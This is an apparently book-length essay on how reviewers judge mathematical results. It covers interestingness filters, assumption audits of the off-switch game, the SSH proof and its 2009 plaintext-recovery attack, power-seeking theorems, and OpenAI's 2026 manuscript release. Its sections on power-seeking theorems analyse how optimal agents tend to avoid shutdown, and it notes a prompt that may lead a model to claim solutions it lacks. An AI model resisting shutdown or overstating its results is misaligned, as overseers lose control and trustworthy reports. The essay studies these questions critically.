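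Mathematics returned to the list in 2025, which Clarivate (2025) credits to extra screening for excessive self-citation, anomalous citation patterns and extreme rates of publication. These filters may well catch people who trade citations, but they would not detect a restated theorem by an author who publishes at a normal pace, because none of them compares the theorem with older ones.

The IMU–ICIAM report separates "occasional poor practice" from systematic bad practice and from fraud. Splitting one result into several thin papers belongs to the mildest category, as does sloppy checking of the existing literature. Selling citations is fraud. A cone metric theorem published long after Du's paper, without mention of it, would be poor practice at worst. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the remedies differ. Fraud calls for an investigation, whereas a minor result calls for a sentence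 in the referee's report that names the older theorem. Khojasteh (2014), in *A note on*, another paper's generalization, did this in a few lines in a public comment, pointing out that its main theorem differed from an earlier one only in a slight change to one condition. (He had an interest in the matter, since the earlier theorem was his and Du's.)

The same working group's recommendations, if adopted, would remove the need to present a modest lemma as a new theory. In *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Agricola, Heller and colleagues (2025) advise institutions to judge people by their best papers and to stop requiring a set number of papers for a PhD. They also suggest creating "low entry" outlets for papers that are original and interesting but not of the highest level.

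### Programs that tried to discard dull theorems

People who programmed computers to produce theorems ran into this problem almost immediately. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang described a program that formed propositions of elementary logic, tested them, and kept the theorems it did not classify as trivial. It went through about 14,000 propositions in an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang was disappointed and wrote that the program had excluded too few theorems because his rules for recognizing triviality were too crude.

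Crude rules let so much through because any list of forbidden patterns misses equally dull theorems of a slightly different form. For example, a rule that throws out "p implies p" may still keep "p and q implies q and p", along with all its variants in three and four letters.

Siemion Fajtlowicz found a better approach in the 1980s with Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs (networks of points and connections). Most of its conjectures are inequalities between numerical properties of a graph. Graffiti first discards any that fail for a graph in its collection. One of its filters then removes conjectures that follow from others by transitivity, such as a ≤ c when the program already has a ≤ b and b ≤ c. Another, which Fajtlowicz called the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps a new bound only if it is better than all the accepted ones for at least one graph in the collection.

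Here is how that works with invented numbers. Suppose Graffiti is looking for upper bounds on some quantity, and has three graphs.

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 | Graph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Best accepted bound | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Candidate A | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Candidate B | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Both candidates are true for every graph in the collection. Graffiti keeps A because it improves the bound on the third graph from 7 to 6, even though it is worse on the first two. It rejects B, which improves nothing. A new statement passes this filter if it improves on the old ones in at least one case, so the filter doesn't require a theory of what makes mathematics interesting.

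Some of the surviving conjectures were good enough for well-known mathematicians to work on. In 1988, for instance, Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the average distance between points in a connected graph is at most its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no connections among them. But the filter compares a conjecture only with what is in the program, so it could not identify a known theorem that the program did not contain.

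A referee would also want to know whether an author used such tools. If a machine proved the theorem in four minutes, the referee has less reason to assume that anyone searched the literature first. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the IMU endorsed in June, asks professional organizations to develop guidelines on disclosing tools and computing resources.

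### Scoring a theorem's interest

Recent work tries to replace hand-written filters with a general measure, such as compression. In a 2024 essay on building an AI mathematician, Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed that a good body of theorems is short to write down but lets many other statements be proved in a few steps. On this view, a restatement is worth little because anything it helps prove could already be proved in about as few steps from the original.

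*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The authors compare the written length of each entry with its length after replacing every definition and theorem it refers to by its full content, down to the primitive symbols. As entries rest on more layers of earlier material, their written length stays about the same while their expanded length grows exponentially. So the mathematics that people choose to keep is highly compressible. But people had already selected everything in Mathlib, so the finding doesn't show that a compression score could pick out the one useful theorem among a thousand new ones.

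A machine could also learn the measure. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly revise small programs that score concepts and conjectures. The scores then steered a system that builds up mathematics from simple starting points. The resulting programs did better than hand-written measures at discovering concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. Scores can be checked in those subjects because what there is to find is already known, which is not the case for debate or shutdown.

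The easiest option is to ask a language model directly. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared how interesting models and people found mathematics problems. Many models broadly agreed with people on average, but most did not reproduce the spread of human opinions, and their reasons matched people's only weakly. A model's opinion may be good enough to decide what to read first, but I wouldn't discard a theorem because of it.

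### Three tests, tried on the off-switch game

The first test is to search for a change of variables that turns the new theorem's hypotheses into those of a known theorem, and the known conclusion back into the new one. Du's function ξ, Haghi's map h and the substitution z = y all do this. A proving agent can help if it is given the older theorem, since a derivation of a few lines is enough to show that the new result is a restatement. A failed search doesn't show that the result is new, as the example with e = (10, 1) illustrates.

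Take the off-switch inequality, by which waiting for a person who knows the benefit U is never worse than acting or shutting down. Suppose a theorist announces a generalization in which shutdown is worth some amount c instead of 0:

E[max(U, c)] ≥ max(E[U], c).

Replacing U by U − c in the old inequality and then adding c to both sides gives the new one. If the machine has two possible actions, worth U and V, and the person picks the best of the three options, the corresponding inequality also follows from using the old one once for each action.

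The second test is to ask the author for an example that the old theorem does not cover, even after the example is translated into the theorem's terms. Banach's theorem is not stated for distances in hours and euros, and the off-switch inequality is not stated for a second action, but both cover those cases once someone has found the translation.

A person who makes mistakes is an example of the right kind. Let G be the expected good the action would do and H the expected harm, so that acting at once is worth G − H. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the action, then waiting is worth (1 − e)G − eH. Comparing this with G − H and with 0 shows that waiting is at least as good as both exactly when

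e ≤ min(G, H)/(G + H).

In the earlier example, G was 6 and H was 4, so the limit is 40%. When e = 0, the condition always holds and the new theorem reduces to the old inequality. When e = 50% in that example, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. The old conclusion is false in that case, so the new theorem could not have been derived from it by substitution. A reviewer would still have to search the literature, because people have studied versions of the game with fallible humans before.

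The third test measures how much a result shortens later proofs. Its net saving is the number of lines it saves across all the proofs that use it, minus the lines needed to state and prove it. A lemma that takes 50 lines and saves 10 lines in each of 12 proofs has a net saving of 70. If only one proof uses it, the library would be 40 lines shorter without it. The saving has to be measured against the best alternative. Most cone metric theorems save almost nothing compared with using Banach's theorem and a line or two of translation.

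This measure can be gamed in the same way as citation counts. Three hundred papers on cone metrics can all use each other's lemmas, and each lemma will then appear to save a lot of work. It is safer to count only proofs whose statements would interest someone outside the topic. In alignment theory, that could mean checking whether a result saves work in proofs about debate or shutdown that other groups were already trying to write.

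### Small lemmas that turned out to matter

These tests can reject valuable results. Banach's principle is valuable because many other theorems use it, but its proof is short and easy. The proof sums a geometric series, so the principle would score badly on any measure that rewards difficulty.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is a harder case for the third test, because it saved very few lines for years after it was proved. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved it in 1984 as a step in a paper about extending functions between abstract spaces. It says that any n points in a high-dimensional space can be moved into a space with only about (log n)/ε² dimensions without changing any distance by more than a factor of 1 ± ε. Computer scientists later made it a standard tool for handling large data sets, such as when searching for the nearest match to a given item.

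The lemma would have passed the second test immediately, though, because its claim about distances was new. So a reviewer should give that test more weight than a low score for later use, at least while the result is recent. A small result that fails both tests can still be added to a shared library with little effort, along with a note naming the theorem it follows from, so that anyone who later finds a use for it can look it up. But funders should not renew a researcher's grant for proving 300 such results.

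## Tracing a theorem's assumptions to the systems it is meant to cover

The off-switch inequality assumes that the person knows whether an action is harmful and that waiting for their decision has no downside. Both assumptions are roughly true when a machine drafts an email for someone to approve, but they fail when a machine trades shares, because a tired clerk may misjudge the trade and the price moves while they read the request. The proof is valid in both settings, but an engineer can rely on its conclusion only in the first.

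An *assumption audit* is a way of finding out which setting one is in. It needs a named target, such as "an email assistant built on a language model and supervised by one clerk", since nobody can judge whether an assumption is true of AI in general. The reviewer then works through four steps:

1. List what the theorem needs, including conditions inside its definitions and features of the target that the mathematical model leaves out.
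2. Mark each item as true, approximately true, untested or false of the target.
3. Where an assumption holds only approximately, work out whether the conclusion survives.
4. Name a decision that someone would make differently if they believed the conclusion.

The third step often requires new mathematics. In the earlier example, waiting for a person who errs with probability e is worth 6 − 10e, and acting at once is worth 2. Suppose that the delay also reduces the value of waiting by w. Then waiting is at least as good as acting only if 10e + w ≤ 4. Waiting is better if the person errs 25% of the time and w is 0 (3.5 against 2), and also if the person never errs and w is 2 (4 against 2). A reviewer who tested the two assumptions separately would therefore have approved both. But if the person errs 25% of the time and w is 2, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the machine does better by acting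 at once.

Some conclusions degrade much faster. Suppose a theorem assumes that a monitor judges every step of a task correctly. A monitor that is right 99% of the time nearly satisfies this assumption, but it has only a 37% chance of making no mistake over 100 independent steps.

For the off-switch game, the decision in step 4 could be whether to let a machine act without confirmation late in a clerk's shift. If nobody can name a decision, the theorem may still help theorists prove something else, but it does not yet bear on the target. Developers who write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) could record the answer there.

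Finding omissions is the hardest part of step 1 because the theorem's statement contains no sign of them. Cryptography has an example whose outcome is known.

### The SSH proof and what its model left out

SSH is a widely used protocol for logging in to a remote computer over a network where others may be listening. It divides data into packets, encrypts them, and attaches to each a *MAC*, a code computed with a secret key that lets the receiver detect tampering. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) identified a theoretical weakness in SSH as specified. It also proved that four slight variants were secure, even against an attacker who can submit altered messages and see how the receiver reacts. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson later recovered parts of the original text from encrypted SSH traffic, as they reported in *Plaintext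 Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009).

Their attack exploits the first four bytes of each packet, which give its length. SSH encrypts these too, so the receiver has to decrypt the first block of a packet before it knows how much data to wait for, and it can check the MAC only when all the data has arrived. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier traffic and sends it as the first block of a new packet.
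2. The receiver decrypts the block and reads its first four bytes as a length.
3. The attacker sends more data in small pieces, and counts how much it takes before the receiver reports a bad MAC. This reveals the length that the receiver read.
4. In the encryption mode that SSH mostly used, called CBC, the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it. The attacker has seen the encrypted blocks, so they can convert the length back into four bytes of the original text.

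OpenSSH, the dominant implementation at the time, made the attack harder. It rejected lengths above 2¹⁸, so in practice the first 14 of the 32 bits had to be zero. The length also had to fit the 16-byte block size, which determined four more bits. A copied block therefore passed both checks with a probability of about one in 262,000, and every failure ended the connection. Albrecht and colleagues recovered all 32 bits reliably only after altering the server to improve the odds. Against an unaltered server, a weaker version that recovers 14 bits succeeded several times, but the full attack did not succeed in the time they had. The main practical danger was to a fixed secret, such as a password, that a program keeps resending over new connections.

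Bellare and colleagues' model left out all the features this attack needs. In the model, the receiver gets each encrypted message whole, there is no length field, and every failure produces the same error. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, 2016) reports that no other model of this type of encryption had allowed for messages that arrive in pieces either.

The proof and the attack overlap less than one might expect:

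| Variant | Proved secure in 2002 | Open to the 2009 attack |
|---|---|---|
| SSH as specified | No | Yes, demonstrated |
| SSH-NPC (CBC with a random starting value for each packet, fixed padding) | No | Yes, argued |
| SSH-$NPC (the same with random padding) | Yes | Yes, argued |
| SSH-CTR (counter mode) | Yes | No |
| SSH-CTRIV-CBC (CBC, starting value from an encrypted counter) | Yes | No |
| SSH-EIV-CBC (CBC, encrypted starting value) | Yes | No |

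The version that Albrecht and colleagues attacked in practice never had a security proof, so it would be wrong to say that cryptographers proved the protocol secure and then broke it. Only SSH-$NPC both had a proof and was open to the attack, and for that variant they argued that the attack would work if someone added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way.

They also described a simpler attack on SSH-$NPC that always reveals which of two messages someone sent. The attacker makes one message contain a block that starts with the number 0 and the other a block that starts with 32, then replays the encrypted block as the start of a new packet. The server reads the number as the packet's length, so it closes the connection if the number is 0 and waits for more data if it is 32. Giving every failure the same error message wouldn't help, because the attacker can see whether the server is waiting.

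The 2002 theorem about SSH-$NPC is still true, but it assumes that messages arrive whole. An audit would find this assumption false for any SSH server, and without it the conclusion fails for SSH-$NPC. The other three variants resist the attack because the attacker cannot convert the length back into the original text. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, this does not prove that they resist every attack of this type.

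Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, provided such a proof for counter mode. They describe the 2009 attacks as having "partially invalidated" the earlier analysis. In their new model, the attacker may send data in pieces of any size. The receiver stores the pieces, decrypts the first block to learn how much to wait for, and reports different errors for a bad length, a bad MAC and a badly formed packet. They prove that the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most

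2a + 2b + 4c,

where a measures how well the attacker can forge a MAC, and b and c measure how well they can tell the cipher and the MAC function from random functions. If each of these is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, the total is at most 2⁻³⁷. An explicit bound makes the third step of an audit easy, because readers can put in their own estimates.

Paterson and Watson used OpenSSH's own length checks, which made their theorem more realistic but limited it to OpenSSH. The theorem still supported a practical decision, the switch to counter mode, which a British government agency had advised. By early 2016, about 94% of the OpenSSH servers that Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues found in their scans preferred that mode. The same team discovered that OpenSSH's repair of CBC mode still allowed a related attack based on timing. They also had to correct and extend a later security model before they could prove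 anything about newer modes. An audit can go out of date when someone changes the software or thinks of a new way to observe it.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Before the attack on SSH, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, had made a wider complaint in their essay *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, arguing that the term overstates what the proofs guarantee. A security proof is usually a *reduction*, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. Koblitz and Menezes objected that such proofs can contain errors that go unnoticed for years, that their definitions may not cover what real attackers do, and that many reductions are too inefficient to guarantee anything at the key sizes people use.

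Invented numbers illustrate the last objection. Suppose the hard problem takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction turns an attack that takes t steps into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ × t steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. A laptop performs that many in well under a second, so the reduction, though correct, gives a user no useful protection.

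Oded Goldreich, a leading theoretical cryptographer, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, accusing Koblitz and Menezes of basic philosophical flaws and of misunderstanding what theorists had been doing for 25 years. Defenders can also point to the SSH case. Albrecht and colleagues still saw great value in provable security after finding the gap, and two of them built the next model. Three of the four variants with proofs withstood an attack that their model did not cover, and the model was precise enough for people to identify which of its assumptions had failed.

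The SSH case supports the defenders' view that the research was worth doing. It also supports the critics' view of how people should describe the results, since "secure in this model" was accurate but "secure" was not. Proof assistants now largely address the first objection, that proofs can contain errors, but not the other two.

Cryptographers could try the attack on a test server and learn within days that something was missing from the model. Alignment theorists often can't run such a test. If a theorem concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, the theorist has to find the omissions by thinking.

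### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Many people who worry about advanced AI argue that a capable system would seek power whatever its goal, because gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve most goals. Sceptics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

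The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. An *optimal policy* chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time. A state's power here means, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay in state S forever, or avoid it and settle in A, B or C. The four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 orders, and S has the highest reward in 6 of them. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 75%. With 999 alternatives to shutdown, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the orders.

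Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and their overlap with the remaining outcomes meets certain conditions. Then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller. They apply this result to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but allowing any reward. The player tends to avoid dying immediately, because staying alive keeps far more outcomes reachable.

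The definitions of power and optimality do not guarantee that actions leading to higher-power states are optimal more often. In one example with randomly drawn rewards, the first of two actions leads to a state with power 3/4 and the second to a state with power 2/3. But the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, and they acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal. They stated that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to generalize. They added in a footnote that "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, even though people may be more likely to specify some than others.

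Other people have used the theorems in arguments about whether AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines how far the theorems support such arguments and concludes that the leading theorems face five challenges. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) describes the earlier result more narrowly, as one about optimal policies in fully observable environments. It immediately adds that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

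### Auditing the theorems for a language model

Suppose the target is an assistant built on a large language model, which its developers trained partly by reinforcement learning. One could mark the main assumptions like this:

| Assumption | Status for the assistant |
|---|---|
| The number of states is finite | Approximately true |
| The agent observes the whole state | False |
| The policy is optimal | False in general, perhaps approximately true of narrow tasks |
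| States describe situations in the world | Depends on how one models the assistant |
| The reward function describes the agent's goal | Disputed |
| Every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely | False, since developers choose the reward |

The conclusion holds fairly well even when the agent optimizes imperfectly. In the small example, suppose the four rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent settles for any state within 0.1 of the best. Shutdown is then good enough in about 35% of cases, compared with 25% for an optimal agent, so the agent still avoids it in at least 65%. It could accept shutdown in half of all cases only if it settled for states about 0.25 below the best. Turner and Tadepalli also replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing an agent's parameters can redirect it from one outcome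 to others. They considered agents whose choices ranged from optimal to random.

The conclusion depends much more on weighting rewards equally. If developers succeed 90% of the time in making shutdown on request the most rewarding option, an optimal agent in the small example resists at most 10% of the time, however many alternatives it has. The theorem about rearrangements remains true, but we can't use it to work out how often developers succeed.

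What the theorems imply about an assistant also depends on the choice of states. A theorist could define the assistant's state as the text it has written so far, instead of the situation in the world. If every reply then leaves the same number of possible continuations, no reply keeps more options open than another. In that case, the theorems give no reason to expect replies that take power away from people, even if such replies would matter greatly in the world.

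### Turner's later view and the case for the theorems

Turner himself came to think the weakest assumption was the one about goals. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post he had written to explain the theorems, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

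Turner objects that reward is a tool for changing a network during training. It controls how strongly each experience adjusts the network's parameters, so the trained network need not be trying to obtain reward, just as someone who learned good manners through praise need not be trying to obtain praise. A footnote in a revised version of the 2019 paper states the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes roughly true. Turner has since said that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving such theorems. He had once defended the study of optimal policies, arguing that developers often use training algorithms that provably converge to one if run for long enough. He later wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree with a critic who called thinking about optimal policies misguided. He still thinks they can be informative about an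 agent that plans with an internal measure of what it wants, if a network turns out to contain one.

Others think the theorems bear more directly on trained systems. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the goals an agent could have learned that are consistent with its training, and ask what it would do in a new situation where it can avoid shutdown. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the rewards for some other states repeatedly. If each future reward counts for 90% of the one before, a state worth 1 per step is worth 10 in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), so the agent would prefer shutdown to that state only if shutdown were worth more than 10. As the agent gives more weight to the future, a larger share of these goals leads it to avoid shutdown.

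This model differs from Turner and colleagues' original one, where a shut-down agent keeps collecting the same reward forever. An auditor should therefore add the value of shutdown to the list of assumptions. Turner objected that the new results do not apply to trained networks such as large language models, and he considered this limitation more serious than Krakovna and Kramar did.

Even after their assumptions are checked, the theorems support at least the conclusion that an agent does not need human instincts to resist shutdown, because optimal agents without such instincts do so for many reward functions. This is relevant to the original dispute with the sceptics, and it gives developers a reason to test for shutdown avoidance whenever they build a system that plans toward a goal, instead of waiting for signs of ambition. The theorems don't support a numerical estimate of how likely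 the next language model is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad is right to ask for more before anyone uses them in that way.

### Ranking alignment approaches by their assumptions

If audits are useful for single theorems, they might also help compare whole research programs. In an online discussion of formal methods, a commenter proposed a table with one row for each approach to alignment and one column for each assumption. Readers would rank the approaches by how well grounded their assumptions were, and theorists would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better-grounded ones. The commenter's example of a broad assumption was that a model trained purely by self-supervision (roughly, by predicting its data) does not behave strategically. This assumption is almost certainly unjustifiable, but theorists could start from it.

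In such a table, unlike in a theorem count, proving forty more results from the same bad assumption would not improve an approach's rank. The columns would also show when several approaches depend on the same assumption and could therefore all fail together.

People disagree about whether theorists could ever justify the important assumptions well. One side thinks that proofs about simple approximations cannot give reliable guarantees for large models, partly because nobody knows how to formalize biased human overseers realistically. The other side hopes to combine experiments with theorems that rest on general assumptions, such as limits on computing power, and to have engineers track where the theory and the system differ. A table of assumptions would be more useful to the second group, but the first could use it to show how little has changed.

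The ranking is easy to game if authors fill in their own rows. Here are two versions of an invented theorem:

- Suppose a model learned only by predicting text, and suppose such training never produces strategic behavior. Then the model does not mislead its overseer.
- Call a model *plain* if it learned only by predicting text and does not behave strategically. Then no plain model misleads its overseer.

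The first version has an obviously doubtful assumption, which would count against it in the table. The second seems to assume only that the model is plain, which sounds harmless, and in Lean the doubtful part could be in a definition in another file. A reviewer can catch this by filling in the row for an application instead of a theorem. Applying either version to a particular assistant would require showing that the assistant does not behave strategically, so the doubtful claim appears in both rows.

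Averaging the grades would also let authors raise their score by listing more safe assumptions. Suppose one approach has nine assumptions that are each 99% likely to hold and one that is 10% likely, while a second approach has three that are each 80% likely. The first has the higher average, at 90% against 80%. But if the assumptions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 9% for the first approach and 51% for the second. Ranking by the joint probability, or by the weakest assumption, removes the incentive to add safe assumptions.

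No scoring rule would have caught the problem with SSH, though. The four variants with proofs in 2002 shared one security model, so a table of its stated assumptions would have had no column for data that arrives in pieces and could not have separated SSH-$NPC from the three variants that resisted the attack. Someone could have found this omission by following a single packet from its arrival to the error message and asking at each step what an attacker could see. For an AI assistant, the equivalent is to follow one request through the prompt, the tools and the logs, and to write down everything the theorem does not represent.

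## Reviewing hundreds of machine-made results at once

Tracing one theorem's assumptions to a real system can take a specialist several days. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online at once, most of them produced by a model it had not released. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that Nature called the scale unprecedented. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also had to publish a reading guide of about 40 pages, and that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming.

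### What the numbers count

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the post that announced the release, gives few figures. It says that "many" of the results have Lean proofs and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The repository has more detail. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

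Journalists report different totals for the release partly because they count different things. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, counts "more than 350" findings, while others count manuscripts or families.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems given to the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts on the first day |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after three withdrawals |
| 372 | Families of related results |
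| About 156 | Families with a Lean proof, if each family has one main result |

The last row is an estimate based on the repository's statement that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still quoted that figure at the end of November.

Headlines usually reported one of these figures as the number of solved problems. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) does this, although some of the families contain only partial solutions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* claims more in its title than in its text, which warns that a manuscript may contain an error or an already known result.

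We can't reliably estimate the share of attempted problems that the model solves by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%. One problem can lead to several results, and nobody knows yet how many of the unformalized proofs are correct. OpenAI also published only what it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems that the company considered too minor.

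### The missing list of failures

OpenAI published statistics on how many problems the model attempted. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that it should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He said that open science works this way, according to a Spanish-language report in Infobae.

A reviewer would want to know how many problems the model failed to solve, because that affects how many of the published results are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve, and a company publishes everything that looks like a solution, 372 results in all. If the company tried 500 problems, about 3 of the 372 are wrong. If it tried 4,000, about 74 are wrong, or one in five. The published papers could look equally good in both cases. Results that come with a Lean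 proof of the right statement don't have this problem.

Leaving out failures also makes each result look cheaper. In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten older problems and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it had tried 100 problems in total (another invented number), each solution would have cost up to $20,000.

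OpenAI's results had been easier to evaluate in February. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains a model's attempts at all ten questions in the First Proof challenge. Other people had chosen the questions, so anyone could calculate a success rate once experts had graded the answers.

It isn't clear who chose the questions for the October release. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model might be posing its own problems. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, nobody had been trying to solve some of these "open problems".

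OpenAI told the same magazine that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI did not release its prompts, according to Engadget, but the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a line from one in *New Math from OpenAI*. It tells the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full ...". An instruction like this may discourage a model from giving up too early, but it could also encourage the model to claim a solution it doesn't have.

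### Withdrawals and corrections

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in the first manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying what the results assumed.

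Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, whereas Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. This affects how far to trust the remaining manuscripts, since an internal audit might have covered all of them but an outside expert would probably have read only a few.

The 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the release, are those in which someone had found and acted on a problem within a day or so, and the true error rate could be very different. Sutherland expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean checks to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November, which is reassuring only to the extent that people had read the other manuscripts by then.

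Readers wanted to know more than whether the results were correct. Kevin Buzzard told New Scientist that he had looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. This is one specialist's impression of a small sample, but it suggests how much even an expert has to read to find the results that matter to him.

### Praise for single results, complaints about the pile

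Some of the results impressed mathematicians. The model produced a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thought a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics had begun on the day of the release.

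The zeta result is not typical of the release. OpenAI departed from its usual procedure to obtain it, and people edited the paper for readability. About six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis made the result a special case, because the full hypothesis puts all the relevant zeros at real part 1/2. The October proof may still contain ideas useful elsewhere, but anyone tallying the year's theorems would count both.

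Opinions of the writing were generally much lower. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In her essay in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

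Peter Woit, who blogs about mathematics and physics from Columbia University, accused OpenAI of exploiting the credit mathematicians get for solving open problems. Of the criticisms made, this was the closest to Goodhart's law. He argued that a company trying to improve its model would have learned more from a modest number of problems and could have used them to practise writing readable papers.

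OpenAI, by contrast, says it enlarged its tests because its models had saturated the existing mathematics benchmarks, and published the results to advance knowledge. It has promised to pay for workshops and conferences about the major results. The two explanations are compatible, and neither Woit nor anyone else has shown what OpenAI's main motive was, though the motive makes no difference to a mathematician whose thesis problem was solved in the release.

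In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project reaches its potential. Mathematicians may therefore stop telling each other about promising directions. This would be especially bad for alignment theory, where theorists depend on each other to find better ways to word the questions.

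### The letter and the advisory group

The best-known protest came before the October release. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September, more than two dozen Fields medallists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics, Hindustan Times reports. The more than 8,000 signatures mentioned in other reports are those of mathematicians around the world who signed a joint statement, complaining that OpenAI had announced the solution without leaving time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work.

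OpenAI responded by helping to set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI's 21 September post of the same name already claimed that the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It named none of them, so mathematicians could not check the claim.

In recommendations published on 29 September, the group urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It also urged companies to provide formal proofs where possible, and wanted mathematicians to be able to understand and verify results before other research relied on them.

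OpenAI followed part of this advice a week later. It published many Lean proofs, kept a public record of corrections, and included ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it gave only an average for the computing used, withheld the prompts, and didn't name the model. The advisory group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group called publication a first step in human understanding.

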